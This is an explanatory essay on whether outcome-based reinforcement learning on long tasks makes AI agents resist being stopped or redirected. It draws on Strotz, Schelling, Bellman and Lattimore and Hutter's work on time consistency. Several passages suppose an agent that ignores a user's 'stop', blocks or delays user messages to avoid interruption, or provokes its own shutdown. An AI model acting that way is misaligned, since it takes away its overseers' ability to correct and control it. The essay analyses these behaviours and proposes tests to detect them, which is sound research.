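# Does training AI agents on long tasks make them resist a change of plan?

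## Plans, reversals and training episodes

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as reading files and running commands. It uses the results to choose its next step, and often works for hours without human help. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks and behaviour that scores well becomes more common. When the tasks are long and the score depends only on how they end, this training favours agents that finish the work. It is an open question whether it also makes agents resist people who want to stop them or change the plan.

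A user might ask a coding agent to move a company's billing records to a new database. After three hours, the agent has picked a migration tool, rewritten forty files to work with it and run half of the tests. Then the user writes, "Stop, do it another way." How has training made the agent likely to respond?

Training on long tasks may teach an agent nothing specific about how to respond when a user changes the plan partway through. If no training attempt contained such a message, no score depended on the response to it, and the agent's reaction carries over from whatever else it learned about instructions. If some attempts did contain one, the effect depends heavily on the scoring. A program that kept checking for the result the user first asked for would have marked down every attempt in which the agent followed the new instruction. Training may also have shaped what the agent does before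 any message arrives, such as how much it reports along the way or how hard its steps are to reverse.

### Changing one's mind without learning anything

Economists have long studied how people make and abandon plans, and their standard example is a choice between two payments. Many people offered 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 dollars in 31 days choose the 110, because they are waiting a month anyway and one more day seems worth the extra ten dollars. Given a choice between 100 dollars today and 110 tomorrow, many of the same people take the 100. If one of them picked the 110 in the first case and could reconsider on day 30, the choice would then be between 100 dollars today and 110 tomorrow, and the person would switch. This is a preference reversal, a change in how someone ranks two options that is caused by the passage of time and not by new information.

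If an extra ten dollars is always worth the same to this person, the patient choice implies that a dollar on day 31 is worth at least 100/110 of a dollar on day 30, or about 91 cents. The impatient choice implies that a dollar tomorrow is worth at most about 91 cents today. Someone who took the same percentage off for every day of delay could not strictly prefer both the patient and the impatient choice.

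The economist Strotz stated the problem formally in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined a person who has a fixed stock to consume over some period, picks the plan that looks best today, and may reconsider later. He concluded that this person generally will not stick to the plan, even if everything turns out as expected. The weight a person gives to future consumption can depend on the calendar date or on how far away that date is, a distinction earlier theories missed because they treated the present date as fixed. For example, Strotz might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, or because the date is a certain distance away. The weight he gives to the birthday stays the same as the day approaches, but the weight that comes from distance changes, and this change can lead him to abandon his plan.

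The psychiatrist George Ainslie later produced reversals of this kind in pigeons, so they do not require anything like human deliberation. They do not have to involve impatience either. Economists call the general problem "dynamic inconsistency", and Shefrin (2025) lists two kinds of behaviour under that name: putting a task off until tomorrow and then putting it off again, and deciding in advance which risks to accept but changing that decision as events unfold.

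The opposite property is time consistency (or dynamic consistency). A plan is time-consistent if it is judged best at the start and is still judged best at every later point it leads to. For agents, it matters that these later points can be on different branches of the plan. For example, "Use this migration tool, and if it corrupts dates, switch to the other one" is one plan, and an agent that switches after finding corrupted dates has followed it.

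### Binding oneself and binding others

People who expect their preferences to reverse can precommit, which means acting now to restrict what they can choose later. The usual illustration is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song will make him steer for the rocks, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast. Strotz put the passage from the Odyssey at the head of his paper, including the order that the crew must "tighten and add to my bonds" if Ulysses begs for release.

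Strotz also gave everyday examples, such as taking his academic salary in twelve instalments when he could have had it in nine, which meant giving up interest to keep himself from spending the money early. People joined Christmas savings clubs that paid poorly for much the same reason. Strotz argued that a person who foresees a reversal but cannot bind himself should choose the best plan that he will actually follow. Later writers distinguished three kinds of planner. A naive planner does not foresee the reversal, a sophisticated one plans around it, and a resolute one keeps to the original plan without being bound to it. Strotz also explained why people do not precommit far more often. They are uncertain what they will want or what will be on offer, so they will give something up to keep their options open.

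The idea's other founding text, Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), is about a different problem, in which two parties want different outcomes and each waits for the other to give way. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling says he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, without having read the book itself. He then saw it in practice over five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

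Schelling's best-known case is a house that is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer. The seller knows this, so the buyer's claim that he will pay no more than 16,000 is hard to believe. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with an outsider and will forfeit 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than 21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim is now true, and the seller can take 16,000 or keep the house. Schelling noted that the seller could get around this by paying the outsider to release the buyer. Commitments therefore hold better when the people who could undo them are hard to reach. For the same reason, a negotiator can gain from being known to be unavailable for messages, or from sending an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time.

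Strotz and Schelling both describe someone who gains by having fewer options. For Strotz the threat to the plan is the planner's own later self, while for Schelling it is another person, and the binding works because of what it makes that person do. The same difference led the political theorist Jon Elster to revise his view of constitutions. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) he treated them as a way for a people to bind itself. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he partly withdrew this, arguing that those who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as future majorities.

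The scene on the ship contains both kinds of binding. The ropes restrict Ulysses, and he orders the crew to disregard his later instruction. A coding agent that keeps following its original prompt after the user writes "stop" behaves like that crew, except that Ulysses expressly permitted the sailors to ignore him and the user has given no such permission.

### What an agent's training consists of

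An episode is one attempt at a task during training, from the first prompt until the attempt is scored. The agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far in that episode. The policy is the rule that gives the next action for each history. In current agents, the policy is usually a language model that gives a probability for each possible action, so two attempts at the same task can proceed differently.

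The return is the total reward of an episode, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less if γ is below 1, and equally if it is 1. With outcome-based reward, every reward before the last step is zero. The developers might give 1 if the migrated database passes its tests and 0 if it fails, with nothing for choosing a sensible tool in the first hour or writing a clear progress report in the second.

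The agent attempts the migration, say, eight times, and three attempts pass. Roughly speaking, the training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that each action in the passing attempts becomes slightly more probable in the situation where the agent took it, and each action in the five failures slightly less so. It then moves on to another task, and repeats this process many thousands of times. In its simplest form, the algorithm doesn't identify which actions led to success, so it reinforces a pointless detour in a passing attempt as much as the step that fixed the bug. The adjustments for useless actions tend to cancel out only over many episodes, while those for useful actions accumulate.

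This procedure does not guarantee that the policy will have preferences in the sense that Strotz's consumer does. To say that an agent "prefers" one outcome to another is shorthand for how its choices rank them, and a policy's choices may not fit any single ranking. The economic theory still applies in one respect, because the developers choose a single measure for the whole episode and nobody re-weights it halfway through. This is the reason to expect that training on that measure will favour plans without reversals.

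Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning for gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Outcome-based reward is harder to apply to work where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

AI agents can now finish long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the figure for the leading models at around 50 minutes. By May 2026, METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing set of tasks. The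 November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the three hours in the billing example could represent more than a day of skilled human work.

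The parts of a long task in this sense also depend on one another. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. In such work, an early choice constrains everything after it, and a change of plan in the third hour discards more work than one in the first ten minutes.

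### Stopping, redirecting and correcting

In the billing example, the user's "Stop" calls for an interruption, which is an outside intervention that stops the agent or overrides its action before the episode would have ended. "Do it another way" is a redirection, which is a legitimate new instruction in mid-episode that changes what counts as success. The instruction has to be legitimate because agents read a lot of text that nobody with authority over them wrote. An agent that ignores the words "stop work" on a web page has not refused a redirection.

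Agents also change course without being told to. Backtracking means dropping a line of reasoning or action and returning to an earlier point. For example, the agent might find that its migration tool corrupts dates and go back to choose a different one.

Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction, redirection and shutdown without trying to prevent or provoke them. Provoking a shutdown is a failure, like preventing one, because an agent that breaks something on purpose to get shut down is steering its user's decision as much as an agent that hides the off switch.

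In these terms, the opening question has two parts. Does training on long episodes select for plans that the agent does not later undo? If so, does it also lead the agent to prevent people from undoing them?

Whether an agent abandons its own approach and whether it lets its user stop it are separate questions. An agent might never change its approach on its own but still stop as soon as its user tells it to. Another might change approach five times in an hour yet withhold information from its user, because being stopped forfeits the score whichever approach it is trying. Suppose that an uninterrupted attempt succeeds 80 per cent of the time, that one attempt in ten is interrupted, and that an interrupted attempt scores zero. The average score is then 0.72, and any action that prevents the interruptions without otherwise lowering the score raises it to 0.80. Whether training produces and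 reinforces such an action depends on whether interruptions occur in training, how the developers score them, and the learning algorithm.

### Three properties that look alike

When an agent carries on after its user has written "stop", observers are quick to call it "committed to its goal". That phrase can mean that the agent has stable preferences, that it is following a fixed sequence of actions, or that it resists outside change. These have different causes and need different remedies.

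An agent has stable preferences if its ranking of outcomes does not change over time. Strotz deliberately left risk and uncertainty out of his model, so a consumer with stable preferences learns nothing new and does exactly what he planned. This makes stable preferences hard to distinguish from performing a fixed sequence of actions. The difference shows when an agent can be surprised. If a migration tool turns out to mangle dates, an agent with a stable preference for a working database will stop using it, while an agent that has only learned a sequence of steps will keep calling it. Strotz considered it irrational to follow a plan that is no longer the best one just because it used to be.

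An agent resists outside change when it interferes with other people's ability to intervene. A washing machine running through a fixed sequence doesn't resist in this sense, because it does nothing to stop someone from pulling the plug. Schelling's house buyer does, because he arranges matters in advance so that pressure from the seller will fail.

Whether an agent with stable preferences resists a change of plan depends on what it prefers. If its highest priority is to do whatever its user currently wants, it learns from "do it another way" what the user now wants, and it can change its whole plan without changing its preferences. But an agent that most wants to pass the tests in the original prompt has reason to treat the same message as an obstacle, and the more stable that preference is, the more reason it has to get around the message.

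A log in which the agent keeps working after "stop" is consistent with all three properties. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time. The experimenter can make the migration tool fail while the user stays silent, to see whether the agent is running through a fixed sequence. Another test is to give the agent an easy way to delay or block the user's messages before the user sends any, and see whether it acts to keep control of the plan.

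## Why a return fixed at the start favours plans that are not reversed

Strotz's consumer drops his plan because the weights he gives to future dates change as those dates approach. In an ordinary training episode, the rule for adding up rewards stays fixed, so if a policy is optimal under that rule, abandoning its plan halfway through would not improve its expected return.

This holds even if the agent has not written down a plan. "Plan" here means what the agent would do at each later point, which its policy already determines.

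### The value of a history

The value of a history is the average reward a given policy would go on to earn from that point. If the only reward is a final score of 1 for success or 0 for failure, the value is the policy's chance of success from there. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimated such values for a language model's half-finished answers to mathematics problems by having the model complete each one 20 times and averaging the scores.

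Suppose the agent in the billing example can start with a fast migration tool or a slow one. If it starts with the slow tool, it succeeds 72 per cent of the time. If it starts with the fast tool, it does a trial run, which is clean 70 per cent of the time and corrupts dates the other 30 per cent. The agent then either stays with the fast tool or switches to the slow one, which is now less likely to succeed because less time is left. After a clean trial, staying succeeds 90 per cent of the time and switching 60 per cent. After a corrupted trial, staying succeeds 20 per cent of the time and switching 50 per cent.

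| Plan | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tool from the start | given | 0.72 |
| Fast tool, never switch | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Fast tool, always switch | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Fast tool, switch only if the trial corrupts dates | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.78 |

An agent that had to choose all its actions in advance would do best with the slow tool. Starting with the fast tool is better only if the agent will react to the trial run.

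### Splicing in a better ending

The policy that starts with the fast tool and never switches has a value of 0.69 at the start. If the trial run corrupts dates, its value falls to 0.2, whereas switching at that point would give 0.5. Changing the policy to switch only in that case raises its value at the start by 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.09, to 0.78, so the original policy was not the best one.

The same repair works on any policy. Its value at the start is an average over all the histories h that it might have reached by some later step:

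V(start) = Σ P(h) × [R(h) + V(h)]

Here P(h) is the probability that the policy reaches h, R(h) is the reward it has collected by then, and V(h) is the value of h. If a different continuation from one of these histories is better by δ, switching to it at h adds P(h) × δ to the value at the start and leaves the other terms unchanged. This is a gain whenever the policy has any chance of reaching h. So if a policy has the highest possible value at the start, no other continuation is better at any history it can reach. Discounting by a constant factor γ shrinks the gain but leaves it positive.

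This is the principle of optimality, which the mathematician Richard Bellman set out in the early 1950s. Under this principle, whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the situation it leads to. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) begins with processes whose return depends only on their final state, as with outcome-based reward. Where decisions have random results, Bellman used the average return.

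Bellman wanted the principle for computation. LaValle's *Optimal Fixed-Length Plans* (2020) points out that the time needed to try every sequence of actions grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With ten options at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences. Working backwards takes far less computation. In the migration example, the best choice after a clean trial is to stay (0.9) and the best choice after a corrupted one is to switch (0.5), so at the start the fast tool is worth 0.78 and the slow one 0.72. Each step of this calculation finds what someone deciding afresh at that point would do, and together these choices form the plan that is best from the start, which is not always true for Strotz's consumer.

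The argument rules out better continuations but not equally good ones. If two tools offer the same chance of success and switching between them does not lower the return, a policy can go back and forth and still be optimal.

### Which weights keep a plan in force

The splicing argument assumes that the weights are the same at the start and at the later history. If they changed, a continuation that is better under the later weights might lower the return under the starting weights. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) worked out exactly which changes are harmless in *Time Consistent Discounting*. In their model, an agent at time k gives the weight d(k, t) to a reward that arrives at time t, and the weights may change at every step. The weights are time-consistent if, in every possible environment and at every history, the agent would choose the same action under its current weights as under its earlier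 ones.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that this holds exactly when there is a constant α for each time k, written αₖ, such that

d(k, t) = αₖ × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

The weights that the agent uses later must be a constant multiple of the original ones. This is enough because multiplying every weight by the same positive number scales every plan's value equally, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

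Whenever the ratio between two weights changes over time, some choice of rewards will make the agent reverse its plan. Suppose that at the start the agent gives weight 1 to a reward at step 5 and 0.9 to a reward at step 6, but by step 4 the second weight has fallen to 0.8 while the first is still 1. The agent can have a reward of 0.85 at step 5 or a reward of 1 at step 6. At the start, the earlier reward is worth 0.85 and the later one 0.9, so the agent plans to wait. At step 4, the later reward is worth only 0.8, so the agent takes the earlier one. The theorem covers all possible environments, though, and weights that fail its test may never cause a reversal in a task that contains no such choice.

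Lattimore and Hutter also showed that when the weights are time-consistent, an agent gets the same value whether it sticks to its first plan (resolute), re-plans at every step (naive), or plans around its own later choices (sophisticated). None of these planners can gain by precommitting against a later self, and precommitting can make them do worse. For example, an agent that committed to the fast tool before seeing the trial run would cut its chance of success from 0.78 to 0.69.

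This applies only when an agent restricts its own later choices. An agent can raise its return by blocking a user's messages even if its own preferences never reverse, as in the earlier example of interruptions.

### Weights that depend only on delay

Strotz had considered a narrower case, in which the weight of a reward depends only on how far in the future it is. In that case, only one family of weights is time-consistent, and this result follows from the theorem in a few lines.

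Let w(n) be the weight of a reward n steps away, with w(0) = 1. An agent gives a reward at time t the weight w(t − 1) at time 1 and w(t − 2) at time 2. By the theorem, w(t − 2) = α₂ × w(t − 1) for every t from 2 onwards. Setting t = 2 gives w(1) = 1/α₂, which we can call γ. Setting t = 3 gives w(2) = γ × w(1) = γ², setting t = 4 gives w(3) = γ³, and in general w(n) = γⁿ. The weight must therefore fall by the same percentage with each further step of delay, which is exponential discounting. Exponential weights also pass the test, because each passing step multiplies all the remaining weights by the same number, 1/γ.

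Strotz derived this in continuous time and called it the "harmony case". He explained that the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is then the same whether a person judges it in 1956 or in 1957, so someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between the two years would divide it the same way a year later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) restates the result for reinforcement learning and includes γ = 1, where delay does not reduce a reward's value.

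Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. Developers who train an agent can simply write a constant discount factor, γ, into the return.

### Episodes scored once, at the end

Weights can also depend on the date. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to every reward up to a fixed final step H and no weight to anything afterwards. Lattimore and Hutter call this a fixed lifetime. At step 10 the agent still gives the same weights to the steps that remain, so the multiplier in the theorem is 1 and the weights are time-consistent. This doesn't conflict with Strotz's result, because the cut-off stays at step H as the agent approaches it. A cut-off always ten steps ahead would move with the agent and could cause reversals.

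More generally, developers can attach any weight to each date, and the plan that is best at the start will still be best later if the agent keeps using those weights. For example, they could count a reward in the third hour twice as much as one in the second and ignore the first hour. Lattimore and Hutter note that every time-consistent scheme has this form, except that all the weights may be multiplied by a constant.

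A drawback of the fixed lifetime, as they point out, is that it must be known beforehand. Developers know it in training because they set a maximum length for each episode. Manvi, Hong and colleagues describe the standard arrangement for a language model in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026). The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches the maximum length, the only reward comes at that point, and γ is 1. If the score is 1 or 0, the value of an unfinished answer is its probability of ending up correct. Chen and colleagues use the same set-up, and according to *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025), γ = 1 is a common choice for language models.

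Some training does discount later rewards. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats reasoning as an episode of limited length with γ below 1, so speed matters as well as success. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent can choose between a 10-step method that works 60 per cent of the time and a 50-step method that works 80 per cent of the time. The quick method is worth 0.6 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.54, and the slow one 0.8 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.48. With γ = 1, the slow one would be worth more. But an agent that compared them 20 steps earlier would multiply both figures by 0.99²⁰ and reach the same ranking, so this discounting changes which plan is best without giving the agent a reason to reverse its choice later.

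### Changing course as part of the plan

An optimal policy can look inconsistent to someone who watches only its actions. In *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) describe a planner in industry who works out the best sequence of decisions and carries out the first one. A disturbance then leaves the system in a slightly different state than the planner expected. The planner solves the problem again from there, and the new second decision generally differs from the old one. Carpentier and colleagues proved that the inconsistency disappears if the plan is a set of rules that give a decision for each possible state of the system. The original rules then already contain the right response to the disturbance the planner observes.

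In the migration example, the best policy drops the fast tool in 30 per cent of attempts. In the log of such an attempt, the agent would seem to give up on its approach after the first setback, although it had followed its plan exactly. An agent that kept patching the corrupted dates would look more committed but succeed less often. So a return fixed at the start favours whichever option has the best chance of success, whether that is carrying on or changing approach, rather than persistence as such.

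The hours already spent don't matter in themselves, because the value of a history includes only future reward. Forty rewritten files are a reason to continue only if continuing is more likely to succeed than starting again. But having less time left can make an optimal agent less likely to change plan late in an episode. Switching to the slow tool after a corrupted trial succeeds only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for using it from the start.

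A message from the user is also an observation, so a plan can specify how to respond to it. The plans "follow the first instruction unless the user replaces it" and "follow the first instruction whatever the user writes" are equally consistent, and the scoring determines which earns the higher return.

### Trained policies and rare histories

The argument so far describes the best possible policy, but training may produce a much worse one. Manvi and colleagues argue that a single reward at the end guides training poorly on long tasks, because commonly used methods reinforce every step of a successful attempt, including its mistakes.

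Some methods train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value of each history and so give finer guidance. Chen and colleagues tested one on about 5,000 unfinished answers to 1,000 mathematics problems, using a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. On problems new to the critic, its estimates were off by 0.16 to 0.17 on average. Using the model's average score on each problem, and ignoring the unfinished answer, gave an error of 0.164. Part of the critic's error arises because its estimates were checked against rough probabilities, each based on 20 completions, but it had learned almost nothing about which unfinished answers were going well. This does not show that the resulting policy was bad, because the critic only helps with training and does not choose the agent's actions. But the signal pushing the policy towards the optimum was much coarser than the exact values in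 the migration example.

The splicing argument also shows how badly an almost perfect policy can behave after some histories. Suppose the policy's value at the start is within ε of the best possible, and it reaches a certain history with probability p. If another continuation from there were better than the policy's own by more than ε/p, splicing it in would raise the value at the start above the maximum. So the policy can fall short by up to ε/p at that history. With a shortfall of one percentage point at the start, it could be 50 points below the best at a history that it reaches in 2 per cent of attempts. At a history it reaches in 1 per cent of attempts, the limit is 100 points, so an agent whose overall success rate was within a point of the maximum could mishandle every redirection if redirections came up in only one training attempt in a hundred.

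The return does not constrain what a policy would do at histories it never reaches. Bellman's wording covers every possible first decision, which is too strong if "optimal" means only having the highest value at the start. *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* gives a counterexample in which a policy would take a foolish action in a state that it reaches with probability zero, without lowering its value. In the migration example, a policy that always starts with the fast tool can be optimal whatever it would do if someone made it start with the slow one. For the same reason, if stop messages never come up in training, a policy that would obey them and one that would ignore them can have the same return.

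## What breaks time consistency

The splicing argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the agent keeps weighing rewards in the same proportions, the second is that a policy's score is its average return, and the third is that the agent can change its action at one history without changing it at others. If any of these fails, a plan can become time-inconsistent. In most training of language-model agents, the first two either hold or do no harm when they fail, because developers score complete attempts and judge them only from the start. The third is the most likely to fail on long tasks, where agents lose track of what they did earlier.

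### A horizon that moves with the agent

Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the rewards at the current step and the next one, and weighs the two equally. At each step it can collect a reward or wait, and it can collect only once. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At the first step the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At the second step it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. Because the next reward is always larger, the agent always plans to collect at the next step and never does.

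An agent with exponential discounting does collect. If γ is 0.9, the rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 at the first four steps are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583 at the start, so the agent plans to collect at the third step. When it gets there, collecting is worth 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it keeps to the plan.

Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, so their horizon also moves forward with each turn. Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in these programs, presumably because few games offer rewards that keep growing the longer a player waits.

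A sliding horizon can break time consistency. Developers would introduce one if they credited each action only with rewards that arrive within, say, the next fifty steps. They have little reason to do this with outcome-based reward, because every action more than fifty steps from the end would get no credit. The fixed maximum length of a language model's training episodes does not cause time inconsistency. Neither does a user who keeps extending a deadline, since each extension is new information.

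Small inconsistencies in the weights need not do much harm. Lattimore and Hutter proved a limit on how much an agent loses, judged by its starting weights, if it re-plans at every step with whatever weights it has by then. Let D(j, k) be the gap between the weights it uses at times j and k, which is the sum of the differences in weight over all the steps that remain. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

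ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t − 1, t)

where t is the first time at which the best plan has no more than ε of its value still to come. Rounding errors in a discount factor therefore cost almost nothing. Cutting off a consistent set of weights far enough ahead is also cheap. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 ignores everything fifty or more steps away. Its horizon slides, but the rewards it ignores have so little weight that the theorem limits its loss to about 1 per cent of the largest possible return. The two-step agent has no such protection, because each time its horizon moves, the weight of one reward jumps from 0 to 1.

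Lattimore and Hutter also constructed a case in which the loss almost reaches the limit. The gaps add up over the task, so a gap of 0.0001 at each step could produce a loss of about 0.1 over a thousand steps.

### Scores that are not averages

Developers who want a reliable agent might score a policy by its average return minus half the variance, where variance is the average squared distance from the average return. Suppose a coin is tossed. On heads the agent gets a return of 0, and on tails it then chooses between returns of 4 and 2.

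| Plan for tails | Average | Variance | Score at the start | Score after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Take 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

At the start, the better plan is to take 2, but after tails it is better to take 4. The agent's plan already covered tails, so learning the result of the toss is no reason to change the plan.

In *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) trace reversals of this kind to the variance. The splicing argument works for an overall average because it is the average of the averages on each branch. The overall variance is the average of the variances on each branch plus the spread between the branches. In the coin example, all the variance comes from the gap between heads and tails, and taking 2 narrows that gap. Once the coin has landed on tails, the gap drops out of the calculation. Splicing in the 4 therefore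 raises the score after tails by 2 but lowers the score at the start by 0.5.

The plan to take 2 is hard to defend anyway, since taking 4 gives the same result on heads and a better one on tails. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, avoids this fault by averaging only the worst outcomes, such as the worst half, but it can still produce reversals. Suppose an agent's score is the percentage of tests that pass. Half the time, it scores 50 whatever it does. The other half, it must choose between a patch that scores 20 and a rewrite that is equally likely to score 0 or 100.

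If the agent plans to patch, the worst half of its outcomes averages 20. If it plans to rewrite, it scores 0 in a quarter of attempts, 50 in half and 100 in a quarter. The worst half is then equal numbers of 0s and 50s, which average 25, so the rewrite is the better plan at the start. But when the agent comes to choose, the worst half of the rewrite's outcomes are all 0s, so the patch is better. The agent plans to take a risk and then backs out, which is the reverse of the coin example, where it plans to be cautious and then takes the larger prize.

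*Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (2022) explains that Bellman's method of working backwards fails for this measure. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) describes two alternatives. The first is to work out the best plan at the start and forbid any revision. The second is to apply the risk measure one step at a time, using the result at each step as the value in the step before. In the test example, the second method would value the rewrite at 0 both at the later choice and at the start, so the agent would plan to patch and would do so. However, the resulting number is no longer the average of the worst half of final scores, and is harder to interpret.

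*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts with a policy that no other policy uniformly beats, then constructs step-by-step risk measures under which that policy is time-consistent. So time consistency under some risk measure is weak evidence that a policy is good.

Some developers train language models on measures of risk. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of a model's responses to each prompt. *RiskPO* (2025) replaces average reward with a risk measure when training on answers that a program can check, to keep the model from becoming overconfident too early. The method in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) changes only how much weight the algorithm gives each sampled answer, so developers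 can add it to existing training code with few changes.

These methods score complete responses as judged from the prompt. They push the policy towards the response that scores best from that point, even if a different continuation would score better on the same measure halfway through. The agent could still reverse its plan if it searched for the best continuation while it worked and reapplied the risk measure each time.

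If the score is pass or fail, neither of the measures above causes a reversal, even with re-planning. Two plans can differ only in their probability of success, p. The average minus half the variance is p − p(1 − p)/2, which rises with p, and the average of the worst half never falls as p rises. The continuation most likely to succeed is therefore always among the best by either measure.

### The best of several attempts

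Developers of reasoning models sometimes train for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this as maximising the best reward in a set of attempts and not the average one. It looks like the kind of objective that could cause reversals, but for a single task with independent attempts it does not. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

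pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

which rises with p. With eight attempts, raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 raises pass@k from 0.83 to 0.94. At any point in an attempt, whatever gives the best chance of success also gives the best pass@k. The estimate of pass@k that *POPE* (2026) used in training likewise rises with the number of correct attempts at a prompt.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that when answers are either right or wrong, several common training algorithms each maximise some increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. In the simplest algorithm, the function is the probability itself. If developers train only on the correct answers the model produces, the function is close to the logarithm of the probability. For GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, it is close to the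 arcsine of the probability's square root. With only one question, all of these objectives rank policies in the same order.

The two objectives can conflict when a model trains on many questions. With k = 8, a small improvement on a prompt that the model gets right 10 per cent of the time adds about 290 times as much to pass@k as the same improvement on a prompt it gets right 60 per cent of the time. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that training on pass@k can make single attempts worse overall, because all prompts share the same model. But this conflict does not depend on the passage of time.

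Reversals become possible when scores are graded. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) studies this case, with the expected best score of K attempts as the objective. Suppose only the better of two attempts counts. In each attempt, the agent scores 90 half the time whatever it does, and otherwise chooses between a sure 80 and an even chance of 0 or 100. At the start, planning to gamble gives an expected best score of 88.75, and planning to play safe gives 87.5. But if the agent reaches the choice and applies the same objective to two tries from there, gambling gives 75 and playing safe gives 80. This reversal would not affect ordinary training, which scores both attempts from the beginning. It could affect a method that branches several continuations from a half-finished attempt and keeps the best one.

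### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced a puzzle about a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit (payoff 4). The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and if he misses both he will spend the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same and he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so he must use the same rule at both.

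If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by deciding at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Later, he comes to an exit. Under his plan he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so he thinks there is a 0.6 probability that this is the first. Suppose he recalculates the best p and assumes he will use the new value at any later exit as well. His expected payoff is now

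0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = 1/3. He always knew that he would reach an exit, and he wants the same things as before, yet he now wants to change his plan. If he used the new rule at both exits, his average payoff from the start would fall from 4/3 to 1.

The splicing argument does not apply to the driver because he cannot change his action at the second exit alone. Any change there also changes his action at the first exit, where leaving the highway is disastrous.

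Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency. In their view, a driver at one exit controls only what he does there, and should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he will continue at the other exit with probability 2/3, exiting now has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing has an expected payoff of 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

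In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accepted this as one plausible way to model the driver, but not the only one. If his reasoning leads him to change his action at this exit, he might well expect the same reasoning to change it at an identical exit later. They offered no firm solution, although their original paper had called it obvious that the driver should commit to the rule that is best at the start.

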